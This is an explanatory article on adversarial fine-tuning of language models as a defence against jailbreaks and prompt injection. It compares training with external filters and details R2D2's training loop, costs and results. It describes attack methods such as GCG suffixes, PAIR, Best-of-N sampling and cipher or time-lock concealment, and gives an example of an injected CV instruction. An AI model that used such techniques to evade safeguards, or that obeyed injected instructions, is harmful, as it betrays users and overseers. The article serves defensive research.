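# Adversarial fine-tuning of language models: how it defends against attacks and why it is hard to make stable

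## What is adversarial fine-tuning, and which attacks is it meant to stop?

Adversarial fine-tuning further trains a language model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it learns to behave well on them. Researchers also call it adversarial training, a name from computer vision, where the method began. It is meant to make the model resist people who try to get harmful help from it or turn it against its user. This method changes the model itself, whereas a filter leaves the model unchanged and checks its inputs or outputs.

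A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. During training, an algorithm computes a loss for each example, a number that is high when the model's output is bad. It then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and uses it to adjust the weights a little to lower the loss.

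Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples after a model has learned from a very large body of text. Developers use one form of it, refusal training, to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training works well on requests that resemble its examples. Attackers therefore look for inputs that the model should refuse but doesn't, and adversarial fine-tuning adds such inputs to the training data.

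### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a user harmful help it was trained to refuse. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines a jailbreak as the transformation of a request that the model would refuse into a different prompt. The attack succeeds if the response to the new prompt fulfils the original request.

Prompt injection has a different victim. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can attack a model without talking to it, by placing instructions in material it is likely to retrieve, such as a web page. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools, and listed data theft among the consequences. They attribute the weakness to the way applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions.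 *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a harmless example in which an employer asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the CV contains a sentence telling the model to rank that candidate first.

The two attacks call for different behaviour, and so for different training examples. Refusing is enough against a jailbreak, and one stock refusal can serve as the correct answer to thousands of attacks. Against an injected instruction, the model should write the summary of the CV that it would have written without the planted sentence, so each case needs its own correct answer. If the model refused, it would fail the employer, and anyone could disable it by planting a sentence in a document. The model also can't identify an injected instruction by its content alone. "Rank this candidate first" is an acceptable request from the employer,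 and is an attack here because it came from the CV.

### Families of attack

Four families of attack recur in research on adversarial fine-tuning, and they differ in what the attacker changes and how much access the attacker needs.

*Optimised suffixes* are strings of tokens, often gibberish, that an algorithm appends to a harmful request. The best-known algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), swaps tokens one after another and keeps swaps that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. GCG requires access to the model's weights, but *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test suite for attacks and defences, also includes a version that optimises a suffix on several open models and then tries it on others.

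*Automatic rewriting* changes the wording of a prompt but keeps it readable. In PAIR, a second language model proposes a new phrasing and repeatedly revises it based on the target's responses. TAP organises the same search as a tree, while PAP applies a fixed list of persuasion strategies. All three need only the ordinary chat interface.

*Repeated sampling* means trying a request many times. Language models usually choose their next token partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. Best-of-N, the standard version, also makes small random changes to the characters each time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran it for up to 10,000 attempts per request.

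In an attack by *embedding changes*, the attacker leaves the text unchanged and adds small numbers to its embeddings, adjusting these numbers by gradient steps until the harmful answer becomes likely. The altered embeddings generally match no token, as *MIXAT* (2025) points out, so nobody could type such an attack into a chat window. The attack matters to defenders because it takes little compute and can stand in for real attacks during training.

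The list is not complete. Xu and colleagues sort 34 published jailbreak methods into seven types, including conversations that build up to the harmful request over several turns and attacks that exploit a model's weakness in particular languages. According to their table, only six of the 34 require access to the target model's weights.

### The objective and its origin in computer vision

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, intended to make a network give the wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the effect in image classifiers (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). A barely perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and the same change could fool another network trained on different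 pictures.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how many tiny changes to an input can add up to fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of average size 0.1 and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01, in whichever direction pushes the total toward the wrong answer, moves the total by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. That can be enough to change the classifier's decision, even though no single pixel changes visibly.

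The same reasoning led to a fast way to produce attacks, which allowed a practical form of adversarial training. A network for recognizing handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. After training on both ordinary and attacked images, with new attacks computed against the current weights throughout, the error on attacked images fell to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size instead of attacks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked images, depending on the kind of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the training inputs have to be chosen to fool the model.

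Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method into the form that later work has kept:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, such as a picture of a 3, and *y* is the correct answer, "3". The attacker's change is δ, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The network *f* has weights θ, and *L* is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which uses the allowed change that gives the highest loss for this network on this picture. 𝔼 is the average over all pictures. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for the weights that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

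An example with invented numbers shows how the inner maximum affects the choice of weights. It has one picture, three allowed changes and two possible settings of the weights. Setting A has a loss of 0.1 on the untouched picture and of 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0 under the three changes. Setting B has a loss of 0.3 on the untouched picture and of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 under the changes. Ordinary training selects A because its loss on the untouched picture is lower. The min-max objective selects B because its worst-case loss is 0.6, compared with 3.0 for A, even though B does slightly worse on the untouched picture.

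Real images have far too many allowed changes to list, so the inner maximum has to be found by search. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which steps in the direction that raises the loss, moves back inside *S* if the step went too far, and repeats. The trainer then updates the weights on the attacked picture as if it were an ordinary example. How well the training works depends on how close the search comes to the true worst case. For images the evidence was encouraging, because searches from 100,000 random starting points around a single picture kept ending at nearly the same loss. Under the strongest attacks the team tried, its best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR10 collection.

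The formula also guarantees that if the worst-case loss over *S* is small, no change in *S* fools the network, though changes outside *S* may still fool it.

### What carries over to language models

Adversarial training for text uses the same two-part loop. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) still defines the problem as an inner attack and an outer training step, but almost everything inside the formula has a different meaning.

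Text is discrete. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but no token lies 1% of the way from one word to another, so an attacker cannot simply follow the gradient. The alternative is to search among real tokens, but a 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible forms. It is also unclear what the set *S* should contain. In vision, the change must be small enough to preserve the picture's meaning. Mazeika and colleagues note that a jailbreak has no such limit, since any input that draws out the harmful output counts. Trainers therefore have to pick a manageable set. *MIXAT* describes the usual choices: rewordings of a request, the request plus any suffix of a given length, or all points within a small distance of its embeddings. A model may become robust on one of these sets while an attacker uses inputs from another, in which case the guarantee from vision does not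 apply.

A language model's output is also open-ended. A digit classifier has ten possible answers, and making the right one likely makes the other nine unlikely. A harmful request has countless harmful answers, so the others can remain likely when training lowers the probability of one. The training loss for language models therefore usually combines terms that raise the probability of a safe answer, lower the probability of a harmful one, and keep the model useful. Hu and colleagues describe this as a shift from label invariance, where the answer must stay the same when the input changes slightly, to output safety, where the model must not produce harmful text whatever the prompt.

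Finally, someone attacking a chatbot wants a particular kind of answer, whereas any wrong digit counts as a success against a digit classifier. A nonsensical reply to a harmful request is useless to the attacker. Attacks on language models therefore usually fix a target text, often just the opening words of a compliant answer, and search for the input that makes this text most probable. The target is an imperfect proxy for harm, because a model can produce the opening words and then refuse, or comply using different words.

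### The first attempts with language models

Early adversarial training on text mostly followed earlier work on vision in considering only small changes that preserve meaning. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) dropped that restriction and allowed any input. It studied a system that continued short stories and was supposed never to introduce an injury to a character, with a classifier filtering the story generator's output. Contractors wrote passages in which the classifier missed an injury, and the researchers retrained it on these passages. Over several rounds, the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes, or from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested word substitutions. Failures became rarer and milder but did not disappear. The training also changed only the classifier and left the story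 generator as it was.

Researchers next trained the generating model against jailbreaks. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that optimised attacks took too much computation to run during training, so they used a fixed set of harmful prompts, with negative results. The same year, Ge and colleagues produced new attacks four times during training. Mazeika and colleagues' own method, R2D2, went further by continually updating a pool of GCG suffixes against the model as it changed, a process close to the training loop that Goodfellow and colleagues had run on digits a decade earlier.

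### Measuring attack success

Studies report their results as an attack success rate (ASR). For a test set of *N* attack inputs,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's response to the *i*-th input, *y* is the harmful behaviour that the attacker wants, and *c* is 1 if the response shows that behaviour and 0 if it does not. With 30 successes in 200 inputs, the ASR is 15%.

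*c* is harder to determine for text than for images. For images, it compares two labels, but someone has to read a text response, and a large test produces too many for people to read. Searching for stock refusal phrases is easy but crude, because a model may refuse and then comply, or comply with nothing of substance. On the responses that Mazeika and colleagues had people label, this method agreed with the human verdict 69.9% of the time. Their own judge, a language model fine-tuned for the task, agreed 93.2% of the time. Their rules count a clear attempt to comply as a successful attack even if, for example, the code contains errors, so that a model is not rated safe just because it is incompetent. Seemingly minor settings also affect the result. With phrase matching, the permitted response length alone could change the ASR by up to 30%.

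Studies disagree about how far such judges can be trusted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four of them with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks and found them little better than chance. Xu and colleagues found much closer agreement. The ASR from their best judge, a panel of several model instances, differed from the human figure by 0.34 percentage points, and the ASR from Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, differed by 8.33. The results probably differ partly because the human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Its figures therefore cover the contested cases and leave out the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

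The study's warning about false positives still holds, and it matters most for attacks that sample repeatedly. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, an attack with 10,000 attempts will almost certainly be counted as a success, even if the model never produced a harmful response. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction for such errors and the lowest after it. The study did not test adversarially trained models, whose unusual responses may be even harder to judge.

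An ASR also depends on the attack used. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, Xu and colleagues measured rates from 1% for an attack that mutates ready-made templates to 79.5% for one that hides the request inside an innocent-looking task. Careful studies therefore add a worst-case figure, which is either the highest ASR of any single attack or, as *MIXAT* proposes, the share of requests that at least one attack breaks. The second figure can be much higher because different attacks break different requests. For one adversarially trained model in the *MIXAT* tests, none of seven attacks succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but 70% of requests were broken by at least one of them.

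## Why might training the model protect it better than filters placed around it?

A filter is one of several ways to defend a language model without changing it. Developers can also rewrite the prompt before the model receives it, or run the prompt several times and compare the answers. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) called their method in *SmoothLLM* a wrapper around the model, and the word fits all of these defences.

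### How wrapper-style defences work

A perplexity filter screens out gibberish. The probabilities that a language model computes for the next token can also serve to score a text that somebody else wrote. Fluent English gets fairly high probabilities and a string of random tokens gets very low ones. For a prompt *X* of |*X*| tokens, the filter averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities,

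$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

and rejects the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. At 1 in 5,000 it would be 5,000. A long, fluent request can mask a short suffix in the average, so a stricter version scores the text in windows of about ten tokens. The check costs one pass over the prompt.

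Perplexity filters miss attacks written in ordinary prose, because these cause no jump in perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) tested such a filter on injected instructions. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites each prompt and the protected model receives only the new version. A GCG suffix depends on an exact sequence of tokens, which the rewrite usually destroys. The defence requires an extra model call for every prompt, and the rewrite may lose something the user wanted. A disguised request can keep its meaning through a rewrite, and so can an injected instruction, which may be why paraphrasing helped only marginally in Google DeepMind's tests. Attackers can also target the rewriting model, a concern that *Smoothed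 Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises about several defences that rely on a second language model.

SmoothLLM relies on randomised smoothing, a technique from computer vision that adds random noise to several copies of an input and combines the results. It makes *N* copies of the prompt, changes a few per cent of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each response as jailbroken or not, and the system returns one of the responses that agree with the majority. If a random copy defeats the attack with probability α, the vote defeats it with probability

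$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Suppose ten altered copies vote, and α is the chance that any one of them defeats the attack. If α is 0.8, the vote stops the attack 99% of the time. If α is only 0.3, because the attack is readable prose that still works despite a few typing errors, the vote stops it 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single altered copy. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that most altered copies already defeat.

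GCG suffixes are fragile in this way. They succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open chat models, but less than 1% of the time once SmoothLLM used more than six copies. The success rate of PAIR, which produces readable prompts, fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. SmoothLLM calls the model once for each copy, although two copies were enough to cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna to 14%. The typing errors also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the typing errors with rewrites that preserve meaning. It reports a better balance between robustness and usefulness, but the method requires a second model.

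Classifiers label text as safe or unsafe. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model runs, and an output classifier checks the response, often together with the prompt. Llama Guard can do both. Xu and colleagues measured its overhead at 0.8 seconds and about 15 gigabytes of memory. Input classifiers can miss a request that the attacker has split into innocent-looking pieces. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an output classifier has more evidence but has to wait for the response. Protection can also vary by attack. In Xu and colleagues' tests on a Llama 3 model, Llama Guard stopped every previously successful attack by one suffix-based method and none of those by PAIR.

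PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that check each retrieved document or tool output for injected instructions before the agent receives it. Google DeepMind also tried a separate model that is given the user's request and the agent's response, but not the retrieved document, and raises an alarm if the request alone would not explain the response. This adds a model call per response and can miss an injected action that resembles what the user asked for. Any detector also needs a rule for what happens after an alarm, usually to discard the document.

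*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested six wrapper-style defences against five attacks on AI systems that act through a physical or simulated body. It found a consistent trade-off between stopping attacks, staying usable and running efficiently.

### The 2023 baseline tests

When GCG appeared in 2023, nobody knew which defences from computer vision would work for text. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried simple versions of the three main types: detecting attacks, altering the input, and adversarial training. They attacked with 20-token GCG suffixes optimised on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. To measure usefulness, they ran AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers and reports a win rate.

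| Defence | Model | GCG success without and with the defence | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter with windows | Vicuna | 79% → 0% | flags 15% of harmless prompts |
| Paraphrasing by ChatGPT | Vicuna | 79% → 5% | about 10% lower AlpacaEval performance |
| Splitting tokens into smaller pieces | Vicuna | 79% → 52% | win rate 54.4% → 47.6% |
| Training on human-written attacks | Alpaca | 96% → 95% | win rate 48.5% → 47.4% |

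The filter clearly worked best against this attack, but it rejected an average of about one harmless prompt in ten across five models, which is a lot. Paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's compliance rate to that for harmful requests without a suffix. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Splitting tokens raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests without a suffix from 6% to 11%.

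The team then attacked its own defences. To get past the perplexity filter, it added a term to the attack's objective that rewarded fluent suffixes. With a small weight on this term, nearly all the attacks passed the basic filter but only 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the suffixes stopped working. A shorter suffix of ten tokens did better, with an ASR of 52% and a 32% pass rate on the windowed filter. An attacker with access to the rewriting model could defeat paraphrasing more easily. Using GCG, the team found an input that made this model return a ten-token adversarial string unchanged.

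An attempt at adversarial training failed. A single GCG attack could take hours to compute, even on several graphics processors, so the team trained the model on harmful prompts written by people instead. It paired these prompts with a standard refusal and mixed them into ordinary instruction data so that they made up 20% of the examples. The trained model still complied with 89% of plain harmful requests, down from 95%, and GCG worked almost as well as before. A variant that also lowered the probability of the harmful answers ruined the model, which repeated "cannot" or "harm" in response to most instructions. With a smaller share of harmful prompts, it repeated a single token.

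This experiment left out the inner maximum of the min-max objective, since the training data contained no attacks optimised against the model. The result shows that a fixed set of human-written prompts is a poor substitute for such attacks, but it provides little evidence about how well training on optimised attacks would work. The filters' success also depended on the attacks of the time. Jain and colleagues thought the filters worked because the available methods for optimising text were weak and required a lot of computation, and they warned that this could change quickly.

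### The argument for putting the defence in the weights

A trained defence is part of the model's weights, so every copy of the model includes it. If a company releases a model for download, applications built on it have the defence, while the company's filters stay on its own servers. The defence protects against users of those applications, but anyone who has the weights can remove it by fine-tuning the model further.

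Training also adds almost no time or computation when the model runs, because the fine-tuned model does the same arithmetic with different weights. Xu and colleagues compared CircuitBreaker, a fine-tuning defence, with Aligner, in which a second model rewrites the response. CircuitBreaker needed no extra tokens or memory and added 0.2 seconds. Aligner used about 2,300 extra tokens and added 30 seconds. Fine-tuning does take computation beforehand, and a developer has to repeat it for each new model.

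A further argument concerns understanding. A filter is usually smaller than the model it protects, so the model may be able to interpret a disguised request that the filter cannot. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turned this into a theorem, under standard assumptions from cryptography. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long computation to solve. The attack has three steps:

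1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits.
2. A text generator needs random digits to choose among likely tokens. The attacker feeds it the puzzle's digits, and it produces an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the request.

A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one. A second theorem, on output filters, describes harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

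Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof are contrived. The theorem shows that a weaker filter cannot protect some models, but not that a given chatbot is one of them or that training would make a model refuse the request after decoding it. Jain and colleagues cite related work on image classifiers by Tramèr (2022), implying that a strong detector of adversarial images should be as hard to build as a robust classifier. If the same holds for text, building a strong filter would be no easier than making the model itself robust.

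Ciphers are a practical version of the puzzle, and the evidence on them is mixed. Xu and colleagues tested CipherChat, an attack that encodes the conversation. On a Llama 3 model, the filter Llama Guard stopped 22% of the attacks that had previously succeeded, while CircuitBreaker, a training method, stopped all of them. On a Mistral model, Llama Guard did better, stopping 90% compared with CircuitBreaker's 60%. The ability to decode a request evidently doesn't determine which defence works better.

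The case for training is stronger for prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* argues that external filters don't fix the root cause, which is that the model confuses instructions with data. In the job candidate example, a detector that discards the CV stops the attack but also prevents the model from summarizing the CV.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *PIPETTE*, using an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged over five fixed attacks, the undefended agent carried out the injected task in 33% of cases and completed the user's task in 44%. PIGuard reduced these figures to 3% and 34%. An agent that the team trained on attacks carried out the injected task in 0.5% of cases and completed the user's task in 58%. With no injection present, PIGuard did not reduce task completion, which was 64% compared with 62% without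 a defence. The loss came from discarding flagged material, which filters don't have to do. DataFilter, for example, tries to remove only the injected instruction and pass on the remaining text.

### The argument for keeping it outside

A wrapper is easier to change than a trained defence. When a new attack appears, a developer can add a rule the same day or retrain a small classifier within hours, without changing the model. Updating a trained defence requires another round of fine-tuning, then checks that the model has kept its other abilities. A wrapper that needs only inputs and outputs also works with any model, including commercial ones whose weights the developer cannot see. Robey and colleagues considered this compatibility a basic requirement for a defence.

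Keeping the weights fixed also preserves what the model can do. A filter can wrongly reject a prompt, but it doesn't change the answers to prompts that pass. Xu and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy on mathematics and logic with Llama Guard and a small loss with CircuitBreaker. Fine-tuning on attacks can reduce performance much more. In one experiment by He and colleagues, it cut a small Llama model's completion rate on ordinary agent tasks from 40% to 15%.

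Separate filters are also easier to test and adjust. A developer can run a classifier on a labelled collection of prompts, count both kinds of error and move the threshold until the balance is acceptable. Once fine-tuning is finished, the developer has no such threshold to move, and a change made to stop one attack may alter the model's behaviour on unrelated requests. A company can also keep a filter secret while publishing the model. Jain and colleagues noted that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret parameters, and argued that defenders of language models should value the same secrecy.

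A filter can also use the language model's own internal representation of the prompt. Hidden State Guard, which applies a classifier to that representation, was the most effective of the five defences that Xu and colleagues tested. It stopped nearly all the otherwise successful attacks of most types, but did poorly against a multi-turn attack and one that uses languages other than English. The objection that filters capture too little of a prompt's meaning is much weaker for this kind of defence.

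Developers can combine both approaches. *MIXAT* describes external filters as complementary to adversarial training, and Google DeepMind used training as one layer among several.

### What would count as evidence

A useful comparison of training and filters would use the same base model, because the same attack can succeed far more often on one model than on another. It would also hold the rate of wrongly refused requests equal. A low attack success rate means little otherwise, because a filter can stop every attack by blocking every prompt, and a model can do so by refusing everything. For agents, a defense should count as successful only if the agent ignores the injected task and finishes the user's.

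In a fair comparison of fine-tuning and filters, attackers should have the same budget against each defence and know which one they face, because attacks prepared for an undefended model may miss weaknesses that the defence introduces. Some attacks should be of types absent from both the fine-tuning data and the filter's training data. The cost comparison should divide the cost of fine-tuning by the number of prompts the model will serve. A filter may be cheaper for a model that serves few prompts or that its developer soon replaces.

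Training would be the better defense if it stopped more unfamiliar attacks than filters did at the same rate of wrongful refusals. If a regularly retrained classifier did equally well, training would still have a low running cost and could be used in models that people download. For prompt injection, a defense placed around the model would also have to let the agent complete as large a share of its tasks under attack as a trained agent does.

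## How does training on real attack text work, and why is it so expensive?

A developer who trains a model on real attack text has to search for attacks during training, because the attacks must work against the model in its current state. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that this took too much computation to try. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues did it with a model of seven billion weights. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), was the first adversarial training method for language models to lower the success of many kinds of jailbreak at once.

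### The training loop

R2D2 begins with a pool of 180 test cases. Each consists of an attack prompt and its target text. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The program draws eight cases at random from the pool.
2. It runs five steps of GCG on each case against the current weights.
3. It computes the losses on these eight cases and on a batch of ordinary conversations, and updates the weights once.
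4. It puts the changed cases back in the pool. After every 50 updates it resets 20% of the pool, which keeps the attacks varied.

The pool avoids most of the searching. A full GCG attack took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Running eight new attacks for each of 500 updates would have taken 4,000 × 20 minutes, or about 1,330 GPU-hours, not counting the training itself. The whole R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Reusing attacks works because each update changes the weights only slightly, so an attack from a few updates ago is a good starting point for the next search. The drawback is that the search is shallow, with each case receiving about 11 GCG steps on average between resets.

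### The three losses

Let *x* be an attack prompt, *t* its harmful target text and *r* a fixed refusal. Let *u* be an ordinary prompt with a good answer *v*. R2D2 minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x)$$

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{utility}} = -\log p_\theta(v \mid u)$$

Suppose that under an attack, the model gives the harmful text a probability of 0.9 and the refusal 0.05. The away loss is then 2.3 and the toward loss is 3.0. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.8, the losses fall to about 0.1 and 0.2.

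This away loss levels off near zero once the harmful text is unlikely. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) instead minimised log *p*(*t* | *x*), which keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches zero, so they added a cutoff. When they tried R2D2's away loss in their own training, which uses attacks on embeddings, they could not get a model that was both robust and useful.

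A model can bring both the toward and away losses close to zero by answering every prompt with the fixed refusal. Every prompt in these losses is an attack, so a model that refuses everything scores as well as one that refuses only harmful requests. The utility loss penalizes a model that always refuses, because such a model gives the good answers to ordinary prompts a very low probability. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, Mazeika's team found the utility loss necessary for this reason. Even with it, the finished R2D2 model refused many harmless requests.

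### Fixed and regenerated attacks

A developer can instead make a set of attacks once and train on it throughout. This requires only one search, and the same set can be used for several models. But the attacks go out of date, because each suffix is optimised against particular weights and training changes those weights. Once the model refuses everything in the set, the loss is close to zero and the model learns little more, even if a new search would quickly find a suffix that works. A fixed set replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with inputs that used to be near it. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore classify such methods as data augmentation.

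Regenerating the attacks in a few rounds, as Ge and colleagues did, lies between a fixed set and R2D2's constant updating.

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, compared a fixed set of GCG attacks with newly generated ones. They reran R2D2, saved the model at several points, and tested the saved versions on the fixed set. They also ran a new GCG search against three of those versions. After 250 updates, the fixed attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time and the new ones 41.5%. After 500 updates, the figures were 25% and 61.3%. Both were zero after 50 updates, but the model was also refusing harmless requests at that point. The experiment used the fixed set only for testing, but training on a fixed set would have the same weakness, because the model can learn to resist old attacks while new ones of the same type still work.

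### What the search costs

Nearly all the computation goes into testing candidate suffixes. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 640,000 single-token swaps. The gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps will help, so GCG runs the model on a sample of the promising ones to see which works best.

R2D2 tries 512 candidates per GCG step. Xhonneux and colleagues count 513 forward passes (which compute the model's output) and one backward pass (which computes the gradient) per step. Five steps on one attack therefore take 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes.

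Computing the gradient faster would hardly reduce the total computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of the resources attacks require, uses the standard estimate that a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, and adds an allowance for GCG's other operations. With 128 candidates per step, a quarter of R2D2's number, assuming that the gradient takes as much computation as two or four forward passes, instead of three, changed the total by only about 1% on large models.

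Xhonneux and colleagues calculated the cost of a training run with 32 attacks and 224 ordinary examples in each batch:

| Part of one weight update | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Searching for attacks (32 × 2,565) | 82,080 |
| Toward and away losses (2 × 32) | 64 |
| Utility loss | 224 |

The search for attack text accounts for more than 99% of the forward passes. One update of a Mistral 7B model took 1,567.8 seconds (about 26 minutes) on a single A100. At that speed, an assumed 2,000 updates would take about 36 days.

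Their total of 165.6 million forward passes is probably too high for the original experiment. They took the batch size from the published code, but Mazeika and colleagues describe eight attacks per update and 500 updates. With those figures, the search needs about 10.3 million passes, a sixteenth as many.

Even the smaller run takes far more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning. The rerun by Lan and colleagues used the settings that Mazeika's team described and took 187 GPU-hours on H100s, which are newer and faster than A100s. Failed, repeated and debugging jobs took another 97 GPU-hours. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model for the same number of updates took 2.2 GPU-hours on an older type of processor. Larger models also need more computation, since a forward pass through a model with ten times as many weights takes roughly ten times as much.

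As late as 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues wrote in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* that adversarial training with discrete attacks is often impractical for this reason. Their method changes embeddings instead, which replaces the search with a few gradient steps. Other researchers train a second model to write the attacks.

### How well R2D2 worked

Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, which its developer had trained over several rounds against attacks written by people. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

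| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| PAP | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 was the most robust model against GCG, the attack used in its training, and running GCG for more steps did not change that. The training helped much less against PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the whole prompt. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several different attacks. Llama 2 resisted every attack in the table except GCG better than R2D2 did.

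The comparison with Zephyr overstates the benefit of R2D2's adversarial training, because Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but did not train it to refuse harmful requests. Any refusal training would probably have produced some of the improvement, and the experiment did not include a version trained on plain harmful requests to measure how much.

R2D2 complied with 14.2% of harmful requests that had no attack added, but only 5.5% of those with a suffix optimised by GCG. For requests that came with background material, such as a profile of a person, adding the suffix lowered compliance from 48% to 21%. This suggests that the model had partly learned to treat the suffix itself as a sign of harm.

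The rerun also did not reproduce the GCG result: a new search against the final model succeeded 61.3% of the time. Lan and colleagues used a single random seed and trained a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory. They did not test whether either choice explains the difference.

### Training on short suffixes

One way to reduce the computation is to train on shorter suffixes. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that the length of the suffixes used in training needs to grow only with the square root of the length of those used in attacks.

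Their theorem concerns a much simpler problem than a chatbot's. The model receives *N* worked examples, each a list of *d* numbers with a label, and has to predict the label of a new list. The labels follow a linear rule that changes from one prompt to the next, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The attacker appends *M* further examples and shifts each of their lists by a limited distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. If the model trains with *M*<sub>train</sub> altered examples and then faces *M*<sub>test</sub> of them, its expected error is at most

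$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Only the last term depends on the attack. It stays the same if the attack becomes four times as long and the training suffix twice as long, because the numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 16.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but with only one layer and without the usual nonlinear steps.
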